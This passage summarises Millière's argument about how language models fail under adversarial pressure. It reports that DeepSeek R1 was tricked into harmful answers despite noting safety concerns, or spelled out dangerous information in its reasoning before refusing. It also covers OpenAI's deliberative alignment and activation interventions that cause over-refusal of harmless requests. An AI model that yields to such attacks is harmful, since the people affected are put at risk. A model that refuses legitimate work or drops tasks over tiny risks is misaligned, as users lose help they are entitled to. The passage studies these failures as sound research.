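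Models that write out their reasoning before answering can fail too. Millière tried several attacks of this kind on one such model, DeepSeek R1. In some cases the model noted a safety concern in its reasoning but still gave the harmful answer. In others it refused in its answer but had already spelled out the dangerous information while reasoning. Millière concludes that deliberation requires more than noticing a conflict, because the model must also weigh the norms in context, settle the conflict on principle, and act on the result.

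The examples show that these failures happen, but not how often, since Millière presents individual conversations instead of measured rates. The examples are also weak evidence about current models, because R1 dates from January 2025. And a model that mentions a danger and then ignores it may be deliberating badly rather than not deliberating at all.

Millière answers the objection that people fall for the same tricks. Con artists also exploit conflicts between duties, such as an employee's duties to help a colleague and to protect company data. Millière replies that training makes people more resistant, and that they mostly give in when they are hurried, tired or frightened, which can't explain why an AI system gives in.

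The remedy Millière finds most promising resembles the taxi and its judge. In OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", a model first learns to refer to written safety policies in its reasoning. A second model with access to the policies then judges its answers and supplies the reward. OpenAI's o1, trained in this way, blocked more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer legitimate ones. But 28% of attacks still succeeded in a test that used the most effective known techniques.

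Other researchers intervene inside the model to interrupt the patterns of activity that accompany harmful content. Millière objects that attackers can also bypass this, and that it makes models refuse many more harmless requests. An agent with strict priorities fails in a similar way when it gives up its task to avoid a tiny risk.
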